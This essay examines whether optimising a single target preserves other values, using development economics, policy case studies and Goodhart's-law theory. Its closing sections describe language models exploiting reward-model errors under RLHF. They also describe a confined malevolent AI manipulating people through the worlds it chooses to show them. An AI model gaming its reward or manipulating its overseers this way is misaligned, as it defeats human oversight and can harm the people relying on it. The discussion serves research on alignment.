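- political freedoms, including elections and an uncensored press
- economic facilities, meaning opportunities to use resources for consumption, production or exchange
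- social opportunities such as education and health care
- transparency guarantees, which let people rely on what others tell them
- protective security, such as unemployment benefits and famine relief

He argues that these freedoms "reinforce one another". Economic growth raises private incomes and pays for public services. Schooling and health care help the economy grow. They also reduce death rates, which helps to reduce birth rates. Illiteracy restricts people economically by making it hard to do work that demands precise specifications, and politically by making it hard to read newspapers.

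In Sen's main historical examples, education contributes to growth. Japan had a higher literacy rate than Europe in the mid-nineteenth century, before it industrialised. When China turned to markets in 1979, most of its young people could read, whereas about half of India's adults could not when India followed in 1991. Sen thinks this helps to explain why China's reforms achieved so much more. He adds that China's earlier commitment to schools and health care had nothing to do with preparing for a market economy. A government that aimed only to maximise growth might not have provided that education if it had failed to foresee the economic benefit.

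Sen argues that political freedom helps prevent famine. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines mostly kill people who have lost the means to buy food, so a government can prevent deaths by giving them an income, for instance through public employment. Sen considers this easy for any government that makes a serious effort. Democratic governments make the effort because they face elections, opposition parties and newspapers. Authoritarian rulers seldom go hungry themselves and have much less reason to act quickly.

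India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, and Sen writes that famines disappeared once the country had a multiparty democracy and a free press. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, while the government left the policies responsible uncorrected for three years. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, had severe droughts or other natural disasters but no famine.

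In this dispute's terms, a democratic government is an optimiser whose target is staying in office, and feeding people is a means to that target. The argument is persuasive partly because feeding people costs so little that even a weak wish to win the next election should be enough to make a government do it. By the same reasoning, the protection would fail under a ruler who doesn't need anyone's vote.

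Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges the historical claim with the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which took place in independent India, and notes that Sen relies partly on prior assumptions about human motivation. Much depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine. If Bihar does, the claim has an exception, but the mechanism could still make famines rarer or less deadly, which is enough to support the argument that the values are linked.

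Sen's reading of the evidence on growth poses a harder problem for anyone who expects a growth-maximiser to preserve liberty. He rejects the idea that authoritarian government is good for the economy, but he also finds it "extremely plausible" that growth and democracy have no clear relation in either direction. For Sen, the case for democracy still holds because political liberty matters in itself, but a growth-maximiser has no such reason to keep it. Sen also observes that people may not miss democracy's protection while everything is going well, so an optimiser that learned only from good years could easily treat elections as nothing more than lost working time.

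China and India also show that a country can have some of the freedoms Sen regards as mutually reinforcing and go a long time without others. China taught its people to read without allowing them a free press, and half of India's adults were still illiterate after decades of elections.

### Twelve units of effort

A small example shows how an optimiser can keep one unspecified value and abandon another. A society has twelve units of effort to divide among production $x$, education $e$ and friendship $f$. Its wealth is

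$$W = x \times e$$

and the optimiser maximises wealth. Friendship doesn't affect $W$, so it gets nothing. That leaves $e = 12 - x$, and $x(12-x)$ is highest at $x = 6$. The optimiser therefore chooses 6 units of production, 6 of education and 0 of friendship, for a wealth of 36.

The optimiser puts half of the available effort into education, even though education is not part of the objective, because without it wealth would fall from 36 to zero. It has no such reason to keep friendship. If the society began with 4 units of each of the three features, its wealth would be 16, and the optimiser could raise this to 36 by moving the effort spent on friendship into the other two.

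In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a society with wealth $W$ and education $e$ needs $W/e$ units of production, so the resources it uses, less the twelve available, are

$$C(W, e, f) = \frac{W}{e} + e + f - 12$$

Cutting friendship by one unit always frees one unit of effort. But suppose the optimiser tries to keep its wealth of 36 while cutting education from 6 to 4. It now needs 9 units of production, which makes 13 in all, one more than it has. The argument that empties friendship can't get started on education. (It could if machines replaced educated workers, since the formula for wealth would then be different.)

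Defenders of linked values may object that friendship is useless here only because the example assumes it is. If wealth is instead $xe(1 + kf)$, where $k$ measures how much each unit of friendship raises productivity, the wealth-maximising plan still includes no friendship unless $k$ is above one sixth. At $k = 0.1$, the first unit of friendship would make everyone's work 10% more productive, but putting that effort into production and education would still create more wealth. At $k = 1/3$, the best plan has 2 units of friendship and 5 each of production and education, for a wealth of about 41.7. Above the threshold, the best amount of friendship is $4 - 2/(3k)$, which stays below 4 however large $k$ becomes.

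### What a useful value is kept for

As with the apple trees, maximising the target preserves only as much of another feature as serves the target. In the version where friendship has no effect on wealth, people might care about wealth and also about education for its own sake, and so judge a society by wealth multiplied by education. Ignoring friendship, they would choose 4 units of production and 8 of education, and accept a wealth of 32. The wealth-maximiser would stop at 6 units of education, because the other two would reduce wealth by 4, so people would get three-quarters of the education they wanted.

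The optimiser also keeps only the kind of each feature that serves the target. "Education" covers both learning to run a lathe and learning history. If only lathe training adds to wealth, all 6 units go to lathe training. The friendship that remains at $k = 1/3$ would likewise be the productive kind, such as an easy manner between colleagues. A friendship that leads someone to take the afternoon off would count against the target because it reduces wealth.

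Economists call abilities that raise output "human capital". According to Danny Reviews' *Development as Freedom* (2003), Sen's final chapter treats this idea as an advance but still too narrow, because it leaves out what those abilities contribute directly to well-being and freedom. Sen distinguishes freedom's *instrumental* role, as a means to development, from its *constitutive* role, as part of development itself. A very rich person who is forbidden to speak in public lacks something valuable, even if free speech would not raise anyone's income.

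To separate the two roles, Sen imagines a dictator who decides where everyone works and what they produce, and who exactly reproduces the results of a free market. Each person makes the same things, earns the same income and buys the same goods as they would in the market, but would still have good reason to prefer choosing for themselves. Both societies would score the same on an objective that counted only incomes and goods.

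Sen's historical example is slavery in the southern United States. *Time on the Cross*, a study by Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, found that enslaved people's consumption compared well with the incomes of free farm labourers, and that they lived nearly as long as people in France and Holland. Sen acknowledges the controversies around the book but thinks they did not seriously undermine its finding about incomes. A slave owner who wants a large harvest benefits from keeping workers fed and alive, but not from giving them liberty. Enslaved people still ran away. After abolition, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs by offering wages more than double what the workers had received in slavery, but they couldn't keep the gangs together without force.

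## What countries show

People in rich countries generally live longer, eat better and spend more years at school than people in poor ones, which is roughly what one would expect if social goods tended to rise together. How closely these goods go together depends on which ones are counted.

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines a country's consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of welfare. The measure is the fraction of American consumption at which living as a random American would be as good as living as a random person in that country. Among the 13 countries with detailed household data, it has a correlation of 0.98 with income per person, but the two differ by about 35% in a typical country. France, for example, has about two-thirds of American income but 92% of American welfare, because people there live longer, work less and have more equal incomes.

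Both figures can be true because incomes vary so widely. When the richest country in a sample has dozens of times the income of the poorest, an error of a third barely affects the correlation. The measure also includes consumption, which makes up most of income, so some of the correlation is built in. It leaves out the environment. *Air quality in welfare accounting* adds air pollution to the method and finds that this omission can make a country look substantially better or worse off than it is.

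In *National Development Delivers* (2021), the development economist Lant Pritchett avoids the overlap with consumption by using the Social Progress Index, which excludes income by design. The index averages dozens of indicators, such as stunted growth in children, murders, years of schooling and freedom of expression. He predicts each country's score from its income per person, the capability of its government administration and its accumulated experience of democracy. Across 145 countries, these three factors account for 90% of the variation in scores. When they are combined into a single measure of development, no country with low development has high social progress, and no country with high development has low social progress.

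Individual countries can still differ a lot. India scores 50.9 on development and Nepal 24.9, on a scale of about 100, but India's social progress score is slightly lower. Pritchett also finds that development is a poor predictor of political rights, personal safety, inclusiveness and environmental quality. Liberty and equal treatment, which PhilosophyTutor expected to rise with the other values, are among those least closely tied to development.

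The correlation between income and democracy is only 0.49. At middle incomes, Pritchett finds almost every degree of democracy, with Jamaica at 99 out of 100 and Morocco at 12.5. The very rich countries are either long-standing democracies or undemocratic states, and the undemocratic ones are all oil producers except Singapore.

Democracy also does little to predict the other goods after accounting for a country's income and the quality of its administration. Moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top adds about 8 points to the predicted social progress score, compared with 54 points for the same move in administrative capability. For basic needs such as food, water and shelter, the estimate for democracy is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is larger for the index's Opportunity component, but that component includes political rights,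 which are themselves part of democracy.

### Basics and everything else

Pritchett and Lewis (2026), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, concentrate on the goods that do rise with income. They start with 22 measures of living conditions, health, education and the natural environment in 167 countries, and classify a measure as "basic" if its median correlation with the other 21 is at least 0.6. Fourteen qualify. Income accounts for 81% of the variation in a combined index of these fourteen, or 85% in a version they build from more detailed indicators.

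The table shows some of the 22 measures, each scored from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best, so a negative number means things get worse. The middle columns give the predicted change from a very poor country (5th percentile of income) to one at the 60th percentile, and from there to a rich one (95th percentile).

| Measure | Very poor to middle | Middle to rich | Variation that income accounts for |
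|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | +56.4 | +9.1 | 84% |
| Nutrition | +33.8 | +14.7 | 73% |
| Life expectancy | +32.1 | +3.9 | 65% |
| Mental health | +13.3 | −6.5 | 11% |
| Exposure to air pollution | −8.0 | +1.4 | 9% |
| Emissions | −13.5 | −13.5 | 7% |
| Obesity, smoking and substance use | −34.8 | −17.8 | 46% |

Income accounts for a median of only 15% of the variation in the eight measures that fail the test. All five environmental measures fail it.

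Pritchett and Lewis chose the basics by their correlation with one another, so a critic could object that they found a package because they looked for one. They anticipate a similar objection and search for plausible indexes that would weaken their result. In one exercise, they build 100,000 indexes, each time drawing one indicator at random from each of seven areas, including the environment. With equal weights, income still accounts for at least 62% of the variation in each index. With random weights, the lowest figure is 33%, from an index in which wasting in children and fine-particle pollution together make up nearly three-quarters of the weight.

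So the package of basic material goods is real, and hardly depends on how one measures it. PhilosophyTutor's package was wider than that.

### What the correlations leave open

Suppose ten farmers own orchards ranging from 2 to 20 hectares, and each plants half the land with apples and half with bananas. The correlation between their apple and banana harvests is exactly 1, because bigger farms grow more of both. Yet on every farm, planting more of one fruit still leaves less land for the other.

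Countries differ enormously in how much they can produce, and most of them spend some of it on food, some on clinics and some on schools. A bigger budget may therefore bring more of each, even if they compete for money. In a related observation about households, Pritchett and Lewis note that average income differs far more between countries than its distribution does.

The objection from the 2014 thread, that a correlation across ordinary cases need not hold at the maximum, applies here too. None of these countries tried to maximise income alone, since their governments had to satisfy voters, rivals, soldiers or creditors. Comparing them can't show how far an optimiser could raise income by giving up the other goals.

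Pritchett and Lewis don't test what causes what. They rely mainly on the theory of consumer demand, in which people with more money buy more of what they need, and note that some goods, such as education, may also raise income in return. If, as seems likely, demand explains most of the link, nutrition rises with income because hungry people spend money on food. Nutrition is then one use of wealth, and an optimiser that maximised wealth would have no reason to preserve it. For nutrition to rise too, the optimiser would have to leave the money with people who could spend it as they liked. Equatorial Guinea, the one clear exception in the data, earned a high average income from oil while most of its people got very little.

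The relationship also weakens at higher incomes, which is where an optimiser would be heading. Pritchett divides countries into four groups by income and estimates how much social progress rises when income is 1% higher, holding the quality of administration and democracy constant. He estimates 0.26% for the poorest group, 0.32% for the next, 0.05% for the third and −0.10% for the richest. Rich countries have little room to improve on an index that stops at 100, so a flat line is to be expected there, and the small negative figure may mean nothing. But we can't extrapolate the steep line for poor countries to a society far richer than any that exists.

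Studying governments that pushed hard on one target is therefore more useful than finding another correlation, though there are only a few good cases and none of these governments was a pure maximiser.

### Abortion where the law allows it and where it doesn't

PhilosophyTutor's own example was a world chosen for its low abortion rate, which was supposed to have little unwanted pregnancy and little sexism as well. *Unintended pregnancy and abortion by income, region, and the legal status* (Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues, 2020) gives estimates relevant to this example. Many abortions go unrecorded, especially illegal ones, so the estimates come from a statistical model described earlier in *Pregnancies, abortions, and pregnancy intentions* (Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues, 2019). The model estimates pregnancies, abortions and intentions together and uses data from some countries and years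 to fill gaps in others.

For 2015–2019, the annual rates per 1,000 women of reproductive age were:

| Abortion law | Unintended pregnancies | Abortions | Share of unintended pregnancies ending in abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 73 | 36 | 49% |
| Broadly legal | 58 | 40 | 69% |

Unintended pregnancy is less common where abortion is broadly legal, as PhilosophyTutor would have predicted, but abortion is not less common there. Choosing the group of countries with the lower abortion rate would mean choosing the one with restrictive laws and more unintended pregnancies. The revised target, a low *percentage* of pregnancies ending in abortion, would lead to the same choice if applied to unintended pregnancies. Only PhilosophyTutor's further requirement that abortion be freely available rules out the countries with restrictive laws.

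The comparison is fragile, though. A news article about the study reports the figures above under a title that contradicts them, *Abortion rates highest where legally restricted*. This is probably because China and India, both in the broadly legal group, are populous enough to dominate its average. The Guttmacher Institute, the research organisation where Bearak works, finds that without those two, the restrictive countries have the higher abortion rate. Restrictive countries also tend to be poorer and have less access to contraception, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the law. Practice can also differ from the law. Nepal legalised abortion in 2002, but an estimated 57% of abortions there were still illegal in 2014.

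Comparing rates over time avoids some of these problems. In the Guttmacher Institute's revised estimates, the worldwide rate of unintended pregnancy fell from 79 per 1,000 women in 1990–1994 to 64 in 2015–2019. The abortion rate barely changed, going from 40 to 39, because women ended a larger share of their unintended pregnancies.

*Undesired Births, Contraception, and Abortion Before and After the Cairo Consensus* provides newer estimates, extending to 2020–2024, that show how much this varies by region. It gives the rate of undesired births among women who want to avoid pregnancy and the number of abortions per undesired birth. Multiplying the two gives an approximate abortion rate for the same women.

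| Region | Undesired births per 1,000 | Abortions per 1,000 (approximate) | Women using modern contraception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand | 22 → 20 | 68 → 24 | 71% → 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 91 → 41 | 64 → 53 | 69% → 83% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 85 → 21 | 77 → 88 | 56% → 74% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 174 → 103 | 70 → 82 | 26% → 56% |

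*Each pair runs from 1990–1994 to 2020–2024. All columns refer to women who want to avoid pregnancy.*

In the first row, contraception spread and abortion fell by almost two-thirds, which is what PhilosophyTutor had in mind. In Central and Southern Asia, contraception spread faster and undesired births fell by three-quarters, but abortion became somewhat more common. Women there apparently gained more control over whether to have a child, using both contraception and abortion. Low abortion and reproductive freedom go together where contraception has largely replaced abortion, but where women are still gaining access to both, abortion can become more common as reproductive freedom grows.

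### Romania's drive for births

Romania shows how a government can disrupt this package when it pursues another goal. In the mid-1960s, abortion was the country's main method of birth control, with about four abortions for every live birth. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government wanted a larger population, so in October 1966 it issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women, with exceptions for those who were older or already had several children. Modern contraceptives were very hard to obtain.

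At first the policy worked. Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the fertility rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7. Then women got around the ban, mostly through illegal abortion and traditional contraception. By 1983, fertility had fallen back to about 2, and harsher enforcement later in the decade raised it only a little.

The most obvious damage was to women's health. Stephenson, Wagner and colleagues (1992), in *The Public Health Consequences of Restricted Induced Abortion*, report that maternal mortality rose to the highest level in Europe. By 1989 about 170 women died for every 100,000 live births, roughly double the 1966 figure. Illegal abortion caused well over four-fifths of these deaths and killed about 10,000 women over the whole period. The new government legalised abortion in the last days of 1989, and maternal mortality fell by about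 half within a year. This is a single country without a comparison group, but the fall after the repeal was so rapid that it is hard to blame anything other than the ban.

More than 100,000 children were living in Romanian institutions when Ceaușescu's regime fell, many of them abandoned by parents who couldn't support them. The abortion ban was only part of the cause, because Ceaușescu had also spent the 1980s cutting living standards to pay off foreign debt.

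Average results obscure the ban's effect on children in general. *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) compares children born shortly before the ban took effect with those born shortly after. On average, the later group did better at school and at work. Educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so after the ban a larger share of babies came from better-off families. Among children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban did worse.

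Sacrificing women's safety caused terrible loss, but it barely set back the Romanian government's goal of more births. Romanian women gave birth to around nine million children between 1967 and 1989. If each of the 10,000 women who died would otherwise have had two more children, the deaths reduced total births by about 0.2%.

People's refusal to cooperate did hurt the target, which supports PhilosophyTutor's point about cooperation. But resistance only partly protected the women, since those who resisted often risked their lives to do so. The government responded with more surveillance instead of better medicine. A ruler who meets resistance has some reason to offer people what they want and some reason to control them more tightly. The scarcity of births gave Ceaușescu no particular reason to prefer offering people what they wanted.

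### Growth and dirty air in China

China's central government appoints provincial leaders, and for decades it has judged them partly on economic growth. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) examined the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

Other researchers doubt that the incentive was so simple. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) studied members of the party's Central Committee and found that factional ties and education helped people rise, but found no reward for growth. Growth may have mattered more for some posts than for others. In any case, Chinese officials were not pure growth-maximisers, and any damage they did under this pressure was probably less than pure growth-maximisers would have done.

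Air quality clearly suffered. The national plan for 2001–2005 called for a 10% cut in emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that damages the lungs and causes acid rain. According to official figures, emissions rose by about 28% instead. The government set the same target for 2006–2010, but made it binding and took it into account when judging officials. Emissions fell by about 14%.

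*Career Concerns and Multitasking Local Bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) compares Chinese cities where officials came under stronger pressure to reduce pollution with other cities, before and after the government changed how it judged officials. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities under pressure, and so did economic growth. National growth still averaged about 11% a year in 2006–2010, so the slowdown shows up only in the comparison between cities.

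These officials, then, had been able to trade clean air for faster growth, at least over the few years an official usually spends in one post. Sick workers produce less, and over several decades pollution might cost the economy more than it saves, but an official hoping for promotion in three years would have little reason to care.

Health is more complicated, because it improves with income but worsens with pollution. In *Growth, Pollution, and Life Expectancy*, Ebenstein, Fan and colleagues (2015) followed Chinese cities from 1991 to 2012. Life expectancy rose more where incomes grew more. It rose less where the air held more fine particles, mainly because of deaths from heart and lung disease. So the growth target lengthened lives, as the rising-tide view predicts, but by less than cleaner growth would have.

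Adding the missing value to the list helped, but officials could now improve their records by making the measurements look better. When the central government replaced locally controlled air monitors with automatic ones, reported particle pollution immediately rose by about 35%, which suggests that local officials had been understating it (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*).

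Officials could improve river readings without falsifying them, because a monitoring station measures only the water that reaches it from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of a station with factories just downstream. In polluting industries, those upstream were about 24% less productive, apparently because officials enforced the rules strictly on them and left the downstream factories alone. Clean water was on the list, but officials were maximising it only at the monitoring stations, so people who lived downstream of them got much less of the benefit.

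### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the government began publishing annual ratings of English hospitals, based heavily on waiting times. Managers of hospitals with poor ratings could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) use official statistics, audits and inspectors' reports to examine what they call a regime of "targets and terror".

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, after the government had set a four-hour limit. But Bevan and Hood found several ways hospitals had met targets without improving care. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured waiting times. Others kept patients in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because the wait was counted only from when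 the patient entered the building.

In their worst example, a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, but this harm didn't make the target any harder to reach. The case illustrates the resource argument, because a doctor can't see two patients at once and every cancelled follow-up made room for a new patient who counted towards the target.

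Bevan and Hood could not tell how common such cases were, and they say it is difficult to know how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Their evidence therefore does not establish whether the targets did more harm than good. Later studies with comparison groups are more favourable to the targets.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compares England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same regime of targets and penalties. Waiting times for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers looked for signs that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored work or by discharging patients in worse health, and found none. This is consistent with the story of the eye patients, because 25 cases are far too few to show up in national averages.

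*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studies the four-hour limit in emergency departments. An unusually large number of patients left just before the four hours were up, and the paper uses the size of this bunching to estimate how long they would have waited without the limit. The limit shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and treatment and admitted more people to hospital wards, which was expensive. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%.

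The way doctors pursued this target improved survival, even though survival was not part of it. This seems to have happened because admitting a patient to a ward stopped the clock and also gave the patient more care. Sending a sick patient home would have stopped the clock just as well, so the target gave doctors no reason to prefer admission. But they already had a reason, because they cared what happened to their patients and had to answer for those who died.

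## How searching for the highest score changes the result

The officials and managers in those cases chose among the few policies they could think of and carry out. A more capable optimiser compares many more possibilities, including some that nobody has tried. The world with the most of one good may have plenty or little of another, depending on how the two vary across the worlds the optimiser searches.

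### The best of a million worlds

Give each possible world one score for the specified target and another for an unspecified value. Let both scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If an optimiser looks at $n$ worlds at random, the highest target score it finds will on average be about

$$\bigl(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\bigr)^4$$

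This approximation comes from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For a million worlds, it gives an expected highest score of 4.87. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of $r$, the highest-scoring world's expected score on the unspecified value is $4.87r$.

| Correlation between the two scores | Winner's expected score on the unspecified value | Chance that this score is below average |
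|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −2.4 | 99.7% |

When a value the optimiser ignores has a correlation of 0.9 with the value it maximises, the top-scoring world is far above average on the ignored value. With no correlation, it is on average as good as a random world on that value, and only a negative correlation makes it worse. This supports the commenter who argued in 2014 that the top-scoring world need not be bad. The commenter added that a model with no correlation is, if anything, too pessimistic, because people write their criteria to approximate what they want.

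The world that scores highest on one value will still rarely score highest on the other. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, estimates that for a 50% chance of the same world ranking first on both, the correlation between the scores must be 0.78 among ten worlds and 0.91 among a hundred. Among a million worlds, this outcome is nearly impossible even at a correlation of 0.95.

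Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* explains why the top scorer on one measure may not be the top scorer on another, even when the two are correlated. On a scatter plot, two correlated scores form a roughly elliptical cloud. A higher correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but its end stays rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest one. One of Lewis's examples is height and success in basketball. The average player in the NBA, the American professional league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in it.

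The best basketball players are still much taller than most people, so it would be a mistake to conclude that height hardly matters in the sport. Gwern's page warns against this kind of inference. Likewise, the world with the most wealth may not have the most liberty, but it would have a great deal if the two were highly correlated and their scores were normally distributed.

Choosing the world with the highest measured score selects partly for real value and partly for error in the measure, so the winning world's score usually overstates its real value. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this *regressional* Goodhart, the first of their four types, and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

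The world with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is inflated by error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as apparently the easiest type of Goodhart problem to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Suppose each score is the sum of real value and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A world that scores 6 then has an expected real value of 3. The discount lowers the expected value of the top-scoring world but leaves the order of the worlds unchanged, so that world is still the best choice. The order can change if the measure is less reliable for some worlds than for others. A score of 5 with an error variance of 4 implies an expected value of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.5 implies 2.

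The commenter's argument holds without the bell curve. If the errors are independent of real value and equally variable in every world, a world with more real value is always at least as likely to get the highest score as one with less. The winner is therefore, on average, at least as good as a world picked at random, however hard the optimiser searches. The search can leave people worse off than a random draw only if something connects high scores with a lack of what people value.

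### Scarcity among the best worlds

Limited resources can create that connection. In the 2014 thread, one commenter suggested that seeming good and being good are correlated across worlds in general, but that the correlation may turn negative among worlds that already seem very good. In those worlds, an optimiser has already made the improvements that help both, so it has to reduce one to increase the other.

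Suppose the land in each world produces between 0 and 10 loads of fruit, with every total equally likely. Bananas make up between 30% and 70% of the harvest in 99% of worlds, and between 0% and 100% in the remaining 1%. Every share within each range is equally likely.

Fertile worlds tend to have more of both fruits, so the correlation between apples and bananas is about 0.63. If an optimiser picks the world with the most bananas out of a hundred, that world will typically have about 6.3 loads of bananas and 3.2 of apples. The average world has 2.5 loads of apples, so selecting only for bananas also gets people more apples.

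If the optimiser searches a million worlds, the highest-scoring one will typically have about 9.9 loads of bananas and less than a tenth of a load of apples. Someone who knew only the correlation and assumed bell curves would have predicted more than seven loads of apples. That prediction fails because the correlation, like the one among the ten farmers' orchards, came from differences in the total harvest. Among worlds with the full ten loads of fruit, each extra load of bananas means one less load of apples, so the correlation is −1.

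Here a random acceptable world can be better than the top-scoring one. About 95% of the worlds with at least six loads of bananas belong to the ordinary group, so a random pick from them would usually have around three loads of apples. But this works only because most worlds were balanced to begin with. The commenter who had challenged Armstrong suspected a hidden assumption of this kind. Choosing at random among *plausible* worlds brings in human values, because people acting on those values have made some worlds more likely than others. A random draw from every physically possible world would not have this advantage.

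### When the score is sometimes wildly wrong

Even without scarcity, searching hard for the highest score may achieve nothing if the score occasionally contains an enormous error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The normal distribution has a light tail, so extreme values are very rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is real value and $X$ is error. One of their models of optimisation accepts only outcomes with a score of at least $t$ and then raises $t$. They prove two contrasting results for the case in which value and error are independent:

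- If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, and value a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of the accepted outcomes returns to the overall average as $t$ grows.
- If the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

In the table's example, real value follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the error has the same distribution. In the last column, the error is never negative, and it exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)^2$.

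| Lowest score accepted | Expected real value, light-tailed error | Expected real value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.19 |

In the last column, mild selection helps. Beyond a score of about 2, though, a higher score most likely comes from a large error, and real value falls back towards zero. "Catastrophic" is a little misleading here, since the result is no worse than a random choice, although it is worse than stopping at 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies.

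Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and use them to build a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. To stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they usually penalise *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from that of the original model.

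This penalty may not help when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model earns a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so that it exceeds 10,000 once in a hundred million answers. A new model could behave exactly like the original 99.9% of the time and produce one of these extreme answers the other 0.1%. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10, while the KL divergence would be only about 0.01. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the original model would be so unlikely to produce an answer with a reward of 10,000 that the same change would give a KL divergence of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy tail, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

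They then examined two reward models, both small by current standards. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 16,000 answers from a chat model. They also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. The best they found earned so little reward, and was so unlike ordinary text, that using it 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of more than 13.

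Light-tailed rewards are evidence that the errors are light-tailed, but not proof. The guarantee of good outcomes also requires the errors to be independent of real value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. They mention the resource limits in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as one reason.

### Outside the range of experience

An optimiser may also reach conditions that nobody has observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's second type, *extremal* Goodhart, covers cases where the measure takes an extreme value and its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.

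This can happen when people have simplified the relationship between a feature and its value. Suppose a feature $x$ ranges from 0 to 10 in every society so far, and its real value to people is $x - 0.02x^2$. Within that range the squared term is too small to notice. The correlation between $x$ and its value is 0.998, so anyone looking at the data would reasonably conclude that more is better. But the value peaks when $x$ is 25, returns to zero at 50 and reaches −100 at 100.

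The relationship can also change at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere. More measurements near the ground would not reveal the change. Similar cases are the brick-shaped car that goes fast once someone has removed the air and the world that has no abortions because it has no pregnancies.

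*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A noisy measure goes wrong gradually within the observed range, and one can estimate by how much, but the optimiser's behaviour can change sharply beyond that range with little or no warning. PhilosophyTutor's confidence rested on how societies work within the observed range, so extremal Goodhart seems to me the more serious problem for their view.

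Both of these types arise when an optimiser only selects among existing possibilities. Manheim and Garrabrant's third type, *causal* Goodhart, arises when the optimiser intervenes and so changes the relationship it was relying on. For example, someone might use wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills, but many windmills would slow the wind.

The intervention may also act on a cause that both measures share. If pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another, a teacher can raise scores on both by training general test-taking skills. Once every pupil has those skills, they no longer explain differences between pupils, so the correlation between the tests is likely to fall. Raising scores further on one test may then do little for scores on the other. In the crudest case, the teacher raises scores by changing the marks, without teaching the pupils anything.

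The fourth type, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves other agents with goals of their own. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an agent that knows which measure someone will use to choose among options and arranges the options beforehand so that the choice serves its own goal.

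### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A siren world is an extreme version of that last case. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines a malevolent superintelligent AI that people have confined. It can only design future worlds and show them to people, each with a plan that will bring the world about exactly as described if people approve it. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

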